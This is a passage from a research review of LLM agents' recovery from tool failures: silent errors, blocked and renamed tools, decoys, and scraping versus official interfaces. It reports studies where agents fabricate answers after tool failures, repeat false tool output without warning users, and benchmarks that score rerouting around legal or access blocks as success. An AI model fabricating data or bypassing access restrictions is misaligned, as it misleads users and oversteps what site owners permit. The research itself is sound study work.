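With three pairs, one unusual family can change the average substantially, and Qwen contributes much of the difference here. The models in each pair also differ in their training. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote tool calls as plain text, instead of in the format that the harness could run, in an average of 1.8 turns per trial. Those calls never took effect, for a reason unrelated to how well the model reasons about failures.

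All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and the reasoning models had a thinking budget of only 2,048 tokens. Newer models may behave differently, and a larger budget might leave more room to check results.

Kraishan's measure of noticing may put reasoning models at a disadvantage, because it counted an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it as not noticing. A reasoning model can identify a problem in its chain of thought and then make its next call without mentioning the problem in its reply. If reasoning models do this more often than their non-reasoning counterparts, part of the 9.3-point gap comes from what the models write rather than what they notice.

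The replanning measure has a different weakness. An agent that overlooks a corrupted value normally moves on to the next step, which is usually a different call, and Kraishan's definition counts that as a change of plan. Some of the extra "replanning" by reasoning models could therefore come from noticing fewer corrupted values. A higher replanning rate is also not always better, because the best response to a timeout is often to repeat the same call, which counts as no change.

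### Whether newer studies repeat the pattern

Silent failures are still difficult for 2026 models. In the ToolMaze benchmark, Zhu and colleagues found that agents recovered from 81% of temporary open errors but only about 28% of temporary silent ones, even with a prompt that warned them about tool failures. *AgentCheck* (2026) gave five agents identical faulty responses, and all five did worst on stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. When the researchers asked for India's current population and supplied the 2011 census figure with its year, three of the agents still reported it as current.

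The evidence on reasoning is less consistent. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) contradicts Kraishan's result on noticing in Qwen3, the model family in which Kraishan found the largest drop. The researchers altered the results of three tools: a web search, a second language model that summarized documents, and a program that ran code. In one search, for example, the results named a former German chancellor as the current one. The researchers then counted how often the false content appeared in the agent's final answer.

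| Tool | Qwen3-30B, instruct / thinking | Qwen3-235B, instruct / thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 81.9% / 63.1% | 75.7% / 57.7% |
| Document summaries | 42.2% / 32.5% | 38.6% / 35.5% |
| Code | 52.2% / 39.4% | 37.9% / 19.2% |

The thinking models accepted less false content from every tool, but other results included exceptions. For example, when the code tool's errors were very large, the smaller thinking model accepted slightly more of them than its non-thinking counterpart (30.9% against 26.8%).

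One possible explanation for the conflict with Kraishan is that these models could often work out the answer themselves, because they could recall many of the facts in the search questions and do much of the arithmetic. Thinking therefore gave them an answer to compare with the tool's result. Kraishan's agents had to use a tool to find out how much fuel was in a simulated car.

The other explanation is the difference in measurement. Yang and colleagues read the thinking models' reasoning in runs where the models gave a false result from the code tool. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88–96% of those runs and contained the correct value in 64–73%. But across all the models tested, only 4.2% of final answers that repeated false content from the search or code tool included a warning to the user. A judge who read only the visible replies would conclude that these agents had rarely noticed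 a conflict.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* also points to a benefit from reasoning, by comparing the same models with and without it. The study ran four agents on 30 tasks with real files and databases, then repeated the runs with the written reasoning before each action removed. Without reasoning, fabricated answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of faulted runs. The increase was largest, from 38% to 52%, when a tool returned incomplete data, such as half the rows of a sales table. Correct recovery barely changed, at 45.6% with reasoning and 45.5% without. Reasoning therefore made the agents more likely to admit that they lacked an answer, but no more likely to recover correctly.

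That experiment's results match Kraishan's on recovery but not on noticing failures, at least if fabrication is a sign that an agent missed the failure. The comparison is not quite the same, because two of the four agents ran on Llama 3.1 models from 2024, which are not reasoning models.

Two other studies suggest that more thinking has limited value when nothing draws attention to the problem. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), agents had a standing instruction to inspect unexpected tool outputs, and some had a thinking budget of 8,192 tokens, four times Kraishan's. A specific warning attached to a bad result still raised the success rate of agents with this budget by 10 to 26 points (95% interval). *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini on requests to fix bugs that did not exist. The model correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at extra-high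 effort, a difference well within the margin of error.

Reasoning seems to help agents notice failures when they have their own knowledge or other evidence to check a result against, so these results do not support a general rule that reasoning makes agents notice less. Kraishan's finding that noticing and recovery can change independently has firmer support.

### Noticing without acting

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, followed agents from the silent error to the final answer. They recorded real e-commerce workflows, stopped each one at a chosen point, and changed one value in the record. In one case, the altered record showed a user who mostly watched local football as interested in blockchain, because one of the videos had mentioned fan tokens. Ten recent models then continued from that point, so each met the same error after the same history. Calling the original tool again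 would return the correct value only if the agent repeated the same request.

The models noticed the silent errors in 21–34% of runs. This is lower than Kraishan's figure partly because the definition is stricter, requiring the agent to identify an anomaly and also take some step to deal with it. Success rates fell from 72–83% with the correct value to 28–40% with the false one.

Agents often failed even after noticing a problem. Among runs in which the agent noticed one, 65.5% succeeded if it called the original tool again and 38.7% if it did not. Some agents obtained usable evidence but did not keep using it. One reconstructed the correct timestamps for a video and used them in its next call, but then redefined the period the user had asked about and chose the wrong comment.

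Zhang and colleagues also added a step in which the model checked whether each result was trustworthy before using it. The three models tested with this step detected more errors and repeated more calls, but their success rates rose much less, and Claude Opus 4.8's did not rise at all.

The same gap appears in logs of longer runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents notice a mistake and correct it.

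Agents can also overlook helpful information. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) left solutions to the tasks where agents would come across them. On a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs and used it in 37–50%. This is weaker evidence about blocked actions, since an agent might reasonably suspect that it was not supposed to use a ready-made solution. Still, it fits the idea that agents mostly use a tool's output to carry out their existing plan.

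Some evidence suggests that reasoning helps models act on a correct judgement. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) asked models whether a task required a tool and checked whether they then called one. For the instruct version of Qwen3-235B, knowing without acting was 43 percentage points more common than acting without knowing. For the thinking version, the gap was 2 points. No tool had failed in these tasks, but the result is consistent with Kraishan's finding that reasoning models more often changed what they did next.

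### Why a prompt to check results worked in one study and not in the other

The extra instruction for the Claude pair was to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. It barely changed how often they noticed failures. The rate rose by 0.6 points without thinking and 2.5 points with it, which could both be due to chance, and for silent errors it went from 60.6% to 59.6%. But a similar instruction had nearly doubled GPT-3.5's accuracy with the broken calculator.

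Kraishan suggests that the setting explains the difference. The models in the calculator study saw a single output, while an agent has to notice the anomaly in the middle of a task.

The two tests also differed in what the models could check results against. Sun and colleagues found that models caught errors more easily on problems they could solve unaided. A model that knows roughly what 120 × 131 should be needs only a reminder to compare the result with its estimate, but an agent that has just learned a customer's balance from a tool has nothing to compare it with unless it looks for a second source.

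Later experiments with prompts support this explanation. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, an instruction never to invent data cut the rate of fabrication after a permission error from 15% to 6%. The instruction did not help when a tool returned incomplete data (fabrication went from 38% to 40%), because the agents did not know that anything was missing. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), the software around the agent supplies the missing evidence by checking whether results are consistent with each other, for example whether the counts of records that do and don't meet a condition sum to the total. With a warning based on such a check, agents still gave wrong answers about 70% of the time. Adding a sentence that allowed them to answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%. The same sentence without the evidence had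 no effect.

The wording probably matters too. The calculator disclaimer stated that the tool could be wrong, whereas Kraishan asked the models only whether the result was expected. In ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues used a longer prompt to warn models of tool failures and describe how to recover from them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on tasks with a temporary silent failure rose from 6.75% to 43.25%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 5.75% to 27.75%, but MiniMax-M2.7 did not improve. Kraishan's instruction had no effect, but he tested a single sentence on one pair of models, so we can infer little about what a more specific warning could do.

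## How more reasoning changes the search for another tool

When a tool becomes permanently unavailable and calls to it return a clear error message, an agent can easily notice the failure, but retrying is useless. Recovery then depends on finding another tool, or a chain of tools, that gives the same result. Kraishan's comparison of reasoning models with their sibling models rarely included this situation.

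Suppose the statistics office in the trade example retires the function in its official interface that returns a country's exports by partner and year. The figures may still be available through a longer chain of functions. One lists the trading partners' codes, another returns monthly exports for a single code, and the agent has to add up the months. The agent can search for this chain forwards, starting with functions that accept the information it already has, or backwards, starting with functions that return export values and checking what input they need. It then has to choose among the results, call the functions in the right order and remember which ones it has tried.

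### How far success falls when a tool disappears

Three benchmarks remove tools and measure whether agents find replacements. The benchmarks compare different models, so they show how hard the search is but not how much reasoning contributes to it.

In *Hell or High Water*, Wang and colleagues tested three open models as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. All five lost between 36% and 45% of their original success rate when the first relevant function they tried stopped working, even though the error message identified that function by name as unavailable and advised the agent to try a different one. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, fell from 64.0% to 38.9%.

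Much of the difficulty came from the size of the library. In a second version of the test, Wang and colleagues listed the functions in the prompt, so the agent did not have to search for them. With only three functions, Qwen 2.5 72B lost little accuracy when one stopped working. With 81 functions, most of them irrelevant, its accuracy fell below 40% when one was blocked.

In the full version, with 4,450 functions, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results in 53–66% of failures, depending on the model. In another 12–26%, it appeared but the agent never used it. The block did not cause all of these failures. Gemini failed on 489 of the 830 blocked questions, but its success rate without the block implies that it would have failed on about 237 of them anyway.

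*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that choosing a tool was often harder than finding one. The benchmark has 327 tasks about an online shop and 1,665 tools, and every task needs at least five different tool calls. An agent searches for tools by describing the information it has, the information it wants, or both, and each search returns up to 30 tools. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of tasks when nothing was blocked, about 30% when blocks left only one working route, and 11.4% when that route was the longest one available.

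Liu and colleagues counted a call as progress if it produced a value that at least one valid route to the answer required. In failed runs with blocks, 71% of the calls that made no progress came after the agent had already found a tool that would have made progress. Agents tended to use the tools they had found most recently, but the useful tool had often turned up several searches earlier.

These results are compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding because one study counts failed runs and the other counts individual calls. PlanBench-XL's search also matches tools by the type of information they take and return, which probably makes a useful tool easier to find. With a weaker search function, agents may never find a useful tool to choose.

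The direction of the search may matter too. Among the ten models in PlanBench-XL, those that more often searched backwards from the goal tended to solve more tasks (correlation 0.80). Llama 3.1 8B, which solved none, made about 17 forward searches for every backward one. But the better models were also larger or newer, so the correlation doesn't show that searching backwards would have helped the weaker ones.

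### Longer routes and larger models

ToolMaze, a benchmark that Zhu and colleagues built from 270 simulated tools, has four levels that differ in the alternative routes available to the agent. The simplest level has no alternative route. At the second, the agent can use a direct substitute. The third requires it to replace one sequence of tools with another, and the fourth combines several such choices in one task. Agents recovered most often at the second level and progressively less often at the third and fourth.

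Permanent failures were much harder to recover from than temporary ones. Even when the prompt warned agents that tools might fail, they recovered from only 38% of permanent failures that returned an error message, less than half their rate for temporary ones. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell from 77.0% with no fault to 27.0% with a permanent one. The warning raised the latter to 39.5%.

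Some of ToolMaze's permanent errors are refusals, such as a suspended account or a service that is unavailable in the user's region for legal reasons. Zhu and colleagues count an agent as recovered if it gets around these by another working path, so their score measures the ability to reroute and doesn't account for whether the agent should have done so.

The length of the detour did not affect difficulty in *Hell or High Water*, but its problems take at most three steps. In PlanBench-XL, a long remaining route was much harder than a short one, probably because each extra step gives the agent another chance to choose the wrong tool, and agents rarely got back on course after doing so. In PlanBench-XL's unblocked runs, agents most often failed by making some progress, taking one unproductive step and never making progress again.

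Larger model size seems to improve overall performance more than recovery. Wang and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen 2.5 and two of Llama 3.1. The larger models generally solved more tasks but were no better at maintaining their success rate when a function failed. Across the six open-weight models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in success on tasks without faults and 4.9 points in recovery.

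The second comparison needs some caution because the six models come from four developers and differ in much more than size. The recovery figure also includes silent failures, on which nearly every model did badly, leaving little room for size to make a difference. Neither study varied reasoning, though Wang and colleagues tried a few thinking models in preliminary experiments but found them too expensive to test properly.

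### Decoy tools

A search for a replacement can also turn up a tool that looks right and isn't. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing each blocked tool with a decoy. If the agent needed a tool that looks up the status of a refund, its search might return one of three things:

- a tool that fails with an error message;
- a tool that silently returns nonsense, such as a refund status of "tuna";
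- a working tool with a related purpose, such as one that looks up the status of the order.

Agents almost never called the third kind of decoy, which made up at most 3% of the decoys that any model called. Tool names and descriptions seem to have been enough for them to spot the mismatch.

When a tool call failed, agents never passed the error message to another tool as though it were data. But they sometimes searched for the next tool in the chain as though the failed call had returned the data they needed.

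The silent decoys did the most damage. Agents used the false value in a later call in 42% of cases. GPT-5.4 did so in 56% and Llama 3.3 70B in 76%. In the trade example, a silent decoy would be a function that returns the wrong code for a trading partner. Every later call would then work normally but return real export figures for the wrong country.

The models also differed in how their failed runs ended. Of GPT-5.4's failures under blocks, 81% ended with a statement that it could not find the answer, although the prompt stated that every task was solvable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave a wrong value in 66% of its failures, and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without reaching an answer in 85% of its failures.

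Liu and colleagues tested whether persistence helps by intervening whenever an agent was about to finish with a wrong answer and telling it to keep exploring, up to five times per task. Most models gained less than 5 percentage points, even though the message revealed that the answer was wrong, which a real user often would not know. The researchers describe this as a test of more computation, but it gave agents extra turns without changing how much they reasoned before each one. The results therefore do not rule out a benefit from higher reasoning effort.

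### An effort sweep when tools change names

Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on reasoning in *ScrambleToolBench*, where they ran the same models at different effort levels. They gave agents 28 simulated tools for jobs such as reading files and testing network connections, but replaced the tools' names with random ones such as "fn_efc8", so the agent had to work out what each tool did by calling it. Each episode had five tasks in a row, with up to 100 actions for each, so what the agent learned in early tasks could save it work later.

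In the version with "drift", seven of the 28 tool names switched to different tools between one task and the next. A name that had called the tool for reading files might now call the one for listing users. The file-reading tool still existed, but the agent had to find its new name. Each tool returned results in its own format, so an agent could recognize a tool it had used before.

Both models in the effort sweep did better at high effort than at low effort, over 20 episodes in each condition:

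| Model | Names | Tasks solved out of 5, low → high effort | Episodes fully solved, low → high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fixed | 3.40 → 5.00 | 55% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Drifting | 1.25 → 4.90 | 10% → 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Fixed | 4.85 → 5.00 | 85% → 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Drifting | 4.50 → 5.00 | 60% → 100% |

Turning up the effort setting clearly improved recovery in this kind of search. Under drift, Gemini's complete episodes rose from 2 out of 20 to 18, a change far too large to be chance.

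Higher effort improved the two models in different ways. At low effort, every time Gemini failed, it had quit before reaching the limit of 100 actions. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only by running out of actions. Higher effort made Gemini persist and made Sonnet's searches less repetitive. Under drift, Sonnet's calls to names it had already explored fell from an average of 164 to 132.

Part of Gemini's gain may therefore come from giving up less often rather than from better reasoning. Sonnet's gain is better evidence that reasoning improved the search itself, although Sonnet had less room to improve.

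Neither agent used more tokens per solved task at higher effort than at low effort. Under drift, Gemini used about 3,350 tokens per solved task at every effort level. Sonnet used the most at low effort (13,274), compared with 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high. These figures include tokens used in failed episodes. Gemini's total token use rose about fourfold, but so did the number of tasks it solved. Toh and colleagues conclude that more reasoning produces more exhaustive search "at a significantly higher token cost", which fits Gemini's total token use better than either model's use per solved task.

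Even at high effort, Sonnet 5 completed none of its 20 episodes and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed four when the researchers combined drift with random timeouts and a time limit on some procedures.

### The shorter route that agents missed

The agents usually found the renamed tool, but slowly. A quicker method, which Toh and colleagues call cycle tracing, works because the seven tool names had been swapped in a loop.

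When tool names have been swapped in a loop, the agent can use each wrong result to find the next name to try. Suppose its notes record that A reads files, B lists users and C tests the network. After the drift, the agent calls A to read a file and gets a network test instead. Its notes list the network test under C, so it calls C and gets a list of users. The notes list that under B, so it calls B, which now reads files.

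With seven names in the loop, the method needs at most six extra calls to find a tool. Each task requires four tools, and the probability that at least one of them has moved is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{21}{4}}{\binom{28}{4}} \approx 0.71$$

The expected number of extra calls per task is therefore about 0.71 × 6, or 4.25. Trying the other names at random would take about 14 extra calls to find a single tool.

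From the second task onward, Gemini used an average of 28.7 actions per task under drift at high effort, and Sonnet used 36.9. An agent that knew where everything was would need five. Toh and colleagues count every action beyond five as recovery, so by their measure Gemini took 5.6 times as many actions to recover as cycle tracing would, and Sonnet took 7.5 times as many. This overstates the effect of drift, because the same agents used 9.8 and 16.4 actions per task when the names stayed fixed. Subtracting those figures leaves about 19 and 21 extra actions per task, which is still between four and five times as many as cycle tracing needs.

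The researchers also checked how often an agent that saw a name had changed called the next name in the loop within three actions. Gemini did so 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for a random choice among the names it knew. Sonnet's rate was 14.0% at low effort, 11.9% at medium and 14.1% at high, compared with 10.6% for random choice. More reasoning made Sonnet's search more orderly but did not lead it to the shortcut.

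The experiment does not establish why. One obstacle was the agents' incomplete knowledge of the tools. By the end of the first task, Gemini had successfully used about 21 of the 28 tools and Sonnet about 22, and cycle tracing can fail if the loop includes a tool the agent has not learned. But poor memory can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers gave Gemini an updatable written table of tools, its total actions fell from 154.9 to 139.9 per episode, yet it followed the chain only 12.8% of the time, still close to chance. The notes helped it remember tools that had not moved, but it did not use them to work out where the others had moved.

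Another possible reason is that trying everything was good enough, since an agent with 28 names and 100 actions per task could test every tool and still finish. Exhaustive testing would be less practical with thousands of tools or a charge for each call. Real software updates seldom shuffle names in a cycle, so cycle tracing has little practical use. Using a failed attempt to narrow down where to look next is a more general skill, and the agents showed little sign of it here.

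Some agents did not look for another tool because they misdiagnosed the problem. Qwen 3.6 27B had used one tool name to search for files, and after a drift the same name returned empty results. The model treated its file pattern as the problem, which was a plausible explanation, and kept calling the same name with different patterns.

### Where the extra reasoning goes

When Zeng and colleagues ran Kimi-K3 at different levels of reasoning effort, more effort shifted its work from deriving conclusions towards gathering and checking information. The activity that increased most depended on the task. It was verifying results in software repairs, retrieving information in simulated customer service, and interpreting tool output in two sets of general tool-use tasks.

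At higher effort levels, Kimi-K3 thought longer before each turn in customer service, but took about the same number of turns. In software repairs, it also took more turns. Either pattern could help an agent look for a missing tool, since more retrieving should turn up more candidates and more verifying should help it reject a decoy. In PlanBench-XL, though, agents often failed even when their search results already included a useful tool, and retrieving more would not fix that.

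The share of an agent's work that goes into recovering, or responding to something that has gone wrong, can rise too. A rise is not necessarily a good sign, because the agent may only have had more problems to respond to. Zeng and colleagues ran Kimi-K3 at the same effort level in several harnesses, and the share of its visible actions that went into recovering differed by about 20 percentage points in software repairs. The harness with the highest share was one of three that started the agent in the wrong Python environment, which gave it repeated import errors to recover from.

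Most of the extra reasoning went to tasks whose outcome did not change. Between low and high effort, 69% of the additional tokens went to these tasks, and 27% went to tasks that changed from failure to success. Between high and max effort, the shares were 81% and 12%. The researchers did not vary effort on tasks with blocked tools, so these figures can't show whether extra reasoning helps more when an agent has something to recover from. The ScrambleToolBench results suggest it might, since Gemini gained much more from higher effort when the names drifted than when they stayed fixed.

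### When thinking leads to fewer attempts

More reasoning does not always make an agent try more things. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one Qwen3-8B model planned the work and passed it to three helpers, which searched the web, ran code and read files. They could switch thinking on or off separately for the planner and the helpers.

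When only the planner could think, the average number of tool calls per question fell from 2.7 to 1.1, and accuracy on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools, rose from 12.7% to 23.0%. When only the helpers could think, accuracy rose to just 15.8% and the number of calls increased slightly. The benefit came mainly from thinking about which approach to take rather than how to carry out each step.

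Nothing in that experiment was deliberately blocked, and making fewer calls is efficient under those conditions. After a block, the same habit could be harmful. In the trade example, an agent that receives a 403 from the statistics office's page might reason that the office blocks all programs, so its official interface won't work either. The agent would then report, without trying the interface, that the figures are unavailable, even though the interface might have worked on the first call. Each step of this reasoning is plausible, but testing the interface once would have taken less effort and been more reliable.

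Żywot and colleagues' results do not show how often this happens, but they do show that thinking can reduce the number of attempts. In ScrambleToolBench, by contrast, higher effort made Gemini keep going when it would otherwise have quit. Which effect is stronger after a block probably depends on the model and on the consequences of a wasted call, and the answer matters for deciding when an agent should give up.

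### Whether recovery in a chain of thought carries over

Reasoning models often correct themselves while they think, and it is natural to assume that the same habit helps them when a tool fails. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, measured the habit in 15 open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, comparing thinking models with instruct models. A language model labelled 15,282 written answers for behaviours such as self-correction and for errors such as invalid inferences. The recovery rate is the share of answers that were correct among those with at least one labelled error:

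$$\text{Recovery} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{at least one error in the reasoning})$$

Thinking models corrected themselves in roughly 21–55% of answers, depending on the benchmark, compared with 3–15% for instruct models. Their advantage in recovery was much less consistent.

| Benchmark | Thinking models | Instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| VisualPuzzles (visual puzzles) | 23.0% | 8.4% |
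| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| MMMU (academic knowledge with images) | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| LogiQA2 (logical reasoning) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

The measure also counts some answers that are not really recoveries. One of the labelled errors is a "lucky guess", defined as a correct answer with wrong reasoning, so every lucky guess counts as a recovery. Another labelled error is skipping necessary steps. Instruct models did this more than thinking models on the logic benchmark (34% of answers, against 20%) and often still reached the right answer, which may explain much of their apparent advantage there.

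Among answers with at least one error, those in which the model corrected itself were 39 percentage points more likely to be right. Across all answers, expressing doubt, which thinking models also did far more often, went with accuracy about 14 to 16 percentage points lower. Confidence that matched the quality of the reasoning had one of the strongest positive associations with accuracy, but thinking training barely increased it. However, the model that assigned the labels could see the correct answer, so it may have been more inclined to call confidence justified when the answer was right.

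This kind of recovery may not predict recovery from a missing tool. A model can find an error in its own calculation by rereading its work, but rereading does not show an agent what other tools are available. The agent has to search for them, and its success depends on what the search returns and whether it picks the right tool from the results.

Nyandwi and colleagues gave their models no tools, so their results don't show whether the models that most often correct their own reasoning also most often find a replacement for a missing tool. A direct test would measure both abilities in the same models. It would also need to hold general ability constant, since a stronger model is likely to do better at both.

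## From a blocked web page to an official interface or another source

In the trade example, the statistics office's website returned a 403 to the agent's script. The remaining legitimate sources, such as the office's official interface, an archived copy of the page or another organization that publishes the figures, may give different numbers. The interface might return figures that the office revised last week, while an archived copy shows the figures as they were on the day it was saved. Trading partners' import records cover the same shipments but usually include freight and insurance, so their totals differ.

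### Scraping compared with an official interface

Scraping is unreliable even when a site allows it. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, requested 7,293 pages with a simple program that downloads a page's code without running its scripts. About 21.5% of the pages returned a 401, 403 or 429, which mean that the server requires a login, refuses the request or has received too many requests. Another 60.2% returned a 200, the code for success, but about a fifth of those responses contained an empty frame for scripts to fill, a test for bots or an error message instead of the page's main content.

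Together, these figures mean the program got usable content from about 48% of pages. Two-thirds of the sample were sources cited in answers to experts' questions, and the program got usable content from a smaller share of these than of the other groups. The share for popular websites was slightly higher.

A full browser runs the scripts, which avoids some of these failures, but it took a median of 19.7 seconds per page, compared with 1.6 seconds for the simple program. Suppose the statistics office allowed scraping and showed one partner and one year on each page. A table of 150 partners over 20 years would need 3,000 page loads. Loading them one at a time would take about 80 minutes with the simple program or 16 hours in a browser. An official interface might return the whole table in a few calls.

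An official interface also makes permission clearer, because by publishing one the office invites programs to use it, usually within limits such as a registration key and a daily quota. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file in which site owners could specify the interface they prefer agents to use. An agent that received a 403 from the office's page could then look up the approved interface instead of guessing.

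### Browsing and interface calls since 2024

Early agents did much better with official interfaces than with web pages. *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o on WebArena, the benchmark of copied websites. An agent that could only browse solved 14.8% of tasks, one that could only call the sites' APIs solved 29.2%, and one that could do both solved 38.9%. One task was to count a person's changes to a software project. The browsing agent scrolled through a long list until it had used all 15 steps, while the API agent found the answer with three lines of code.

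The benefit depended on what each API offered. GitLab, a site for software projects, had 988 endpoints (addresses that each perform one function), and using them instead of browsing raised success from 12.8% to 43.9%. On a site for managing a shop, the API agent did slightly worse than the browsing agent (20.3% against 22.0%), but an agent that could use both methods reached 41.2%. The copy of Reddit had only 18 endpoints, and the API agent solved 9.4% of the tasks there. After the researchers wrote 13 more endpoints, it solved 18.9%.

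When documentation was missing, Song and colleagues took API calls from the websites' own code. This was harmless on copies built for research. On a live site, however, an undocumented address that a page uses internally is not an official interface, because the owner has not invited programs to use it.

By 2025, the difference in success between browsing and using an interface was smaller. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) tested agents on 91 shopping tasks in four simulated online shops. Averaged over four models, agents completed 57% of tasks by browsing and 62% by calling the shops' own interfaces through MCP. Using the interfaces also cut the time per task from 291 to 62 seconds.

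Browsing was still better for some tasks. When GPT-5 searched for loosely described products, such as a keyboard suited to working remotely, its F1 score was 0.78 by browsing and 0.65 through MCP. The reasoning model did not always do better at browsing. GPT-4.1, which does not reason before it answers, completed every purchase task in the browser, while GPT-5, which does, completed 67%. This is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the two models differ in many other ways.

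*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that used a browser with agents that wrote commands to call APIs directly, on 729 tasks across three business platforms. Success rates differed little between them for three of the four models tested. The API agents cost less with every model.

| Study and model | Success by browsing | Success by interface | Cost per task, browsing → interface |
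|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, GPT-4o | 14.8% | 29.2% | $0.10 → $1.20 |
| Steiner and colleagues, average of four models | 57% | 62% | $0.52 → $0.27 |
| Bechard and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2% | 72.7% | $3.29 → $0.56 |
| Bechard and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9% | 78.7% | $3.97 → $1.22 |
| Bechard and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 73.4% | 73.5% | $0.43 → $0.19 |
| Bechard and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9% | 77.5% | $0.69 → $0.09 |

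The studies used different tasks, so only the two routes in the same row can be compared. API calls cost more in 2024 because the agent's prompt had to list hundreds of endpoints.

Comparisons on other kinds of software also find that agents no longer generally succeed more often through an interface than through the screen. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, gave the same model either screen controls or text commands for four tasks, such as finding a place in a simulated building. The scores were within four points. In *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), the strongest agent that worked through the screen passed 59.1% of tasks, and the strongest that used a library of prewritten commands passed 48.2%. When the researchers filled gaps in the library, the score with commands rose to 69.3%.

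A capable agent may do just as well in a browser as through an official interface if the site allows it. The main reasons to prefer the official interface after a 403 today are therefore permission, speed and cost.

### What official interfaces leave out

An official interface helps only if it covers what the user wants. *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* (Peng, 2026) checked 1,299 features of 30 software products and found that programs could fully use 71.5% of them through an official interface. Another 16.5% were partly available, for instance because a program could read data but not change it, and 12.0% were unavailable. The sample included only products with public documentation for developers, so coverage across all software is probably lower.

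Peng then gave Claude Opus 4.8 tasks on ten systems and allowed it to act only through their APIs. It completed 56 of the 58 tasks the APIs covered. With the documentation reduced to a list of addresses, it completed 50. It completed none of the 19 tasks that the APIs did not cover.

Some gaps in an official interface are hard to detect. In experiments by Bechard and colleagues, agents had to use an administrator's feature for acting as another user. The browsing agent did this in two clicks. The API agent found an address that seemed right and received a 200 success code, but nothing changed because the feature depended on information stored in the browser.

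Browsing and interface calls can therefore complement each other. On one platform with 330 tasks, the API agent solved 55 that the browsing agent could not, and the browsing agent solved 51 that the API agent could not. An agent that always chose the better route would have solved 89.1%, compared with 73.6% for the better of the two alone. But when the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 both routes, it solved only 72.1%. It often used the browser for jobs that a few API calls could have done, such as filtering a list, and ran out of turns. Claude Opus 4.6 benefited from having both and solved 83.0%.

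*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends using structured calls where they are adequate and authorized, falling back to the screen when necessary, and applying the same policy to both. Under that rule, an agent that lacks permission to read a record through an API should not open it in a browser to get around the restriction.

### How AgentHeal blocks a page

*AgentHeal* tests the wider search that begins when the requested page is out of reach. Its nine families of barrier fall into four groups:

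| Group | Families |
|---|---|
| Moved or missing content | Deleted or moved pages; retired versions of an address or interface; pages that still load but no longer hold the needed data |
| User gates | Checks that the visitor is human; logins |
| Access protection | Paywalls; rules against bots; legal restrictions, such as regional blocks |
| Service unavailable | Rate limits and outages that last for the whole run |

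The main test takes place in a simulated web of 161 sites, including publishers, shops, a search engine and a web archive. The researchers wrote 225 goals, 25 for each family. Each goal appears in three versions (open, blocked with an acceptable alternative, and blocked without one), which makes 675 tasks. The request is identical in all three, so the agent cannot tell from the wording whether to keep looking.

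Every request links directly to the page, which avoids a problem in some fault-injection experiments where the agent never used the broken tool. The sandbox's search engine mostly returns misleading results, and the acceptable sources are in places such as archives and scholarly indexes. Reaching one takes 4.2 steps on average, and an agent can take up to 60.

The second part of the benchmark replays 180 real barriers, 20 per family, from 121 sites. The barriers include dead links from Wikipedia citations and paywalled articles with free preprints. The researchers recorded the sites' responses in October 2026 so that every agent sees the same responses.

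### Copies, other versions and look-alikes

*AgentHeal* sorts possible replacements by their relationship to the requested page:

| Replacement | Definition | In the trade example |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | The same work in the same version | An archived page with the same release of the figures |
| Another version | The same work in a different version | Last year's release, from before the office revised the figures |
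| Look-alike | A different work, or one of unknown origin | An anonymous re-upload, or the trading partners' import records |

The office's official interface would count as a copy if it returned the release the user asked for, and as another version if it returned a newer one.

In the sandbox, the researchers gave every copy of the requested version the same answer, and every other version and look-alike a different one, so they can tell from the value in an agent's report which source it used. An agent that took the first result can't match the score of one that searched carefully just by giving an equally plausible number.

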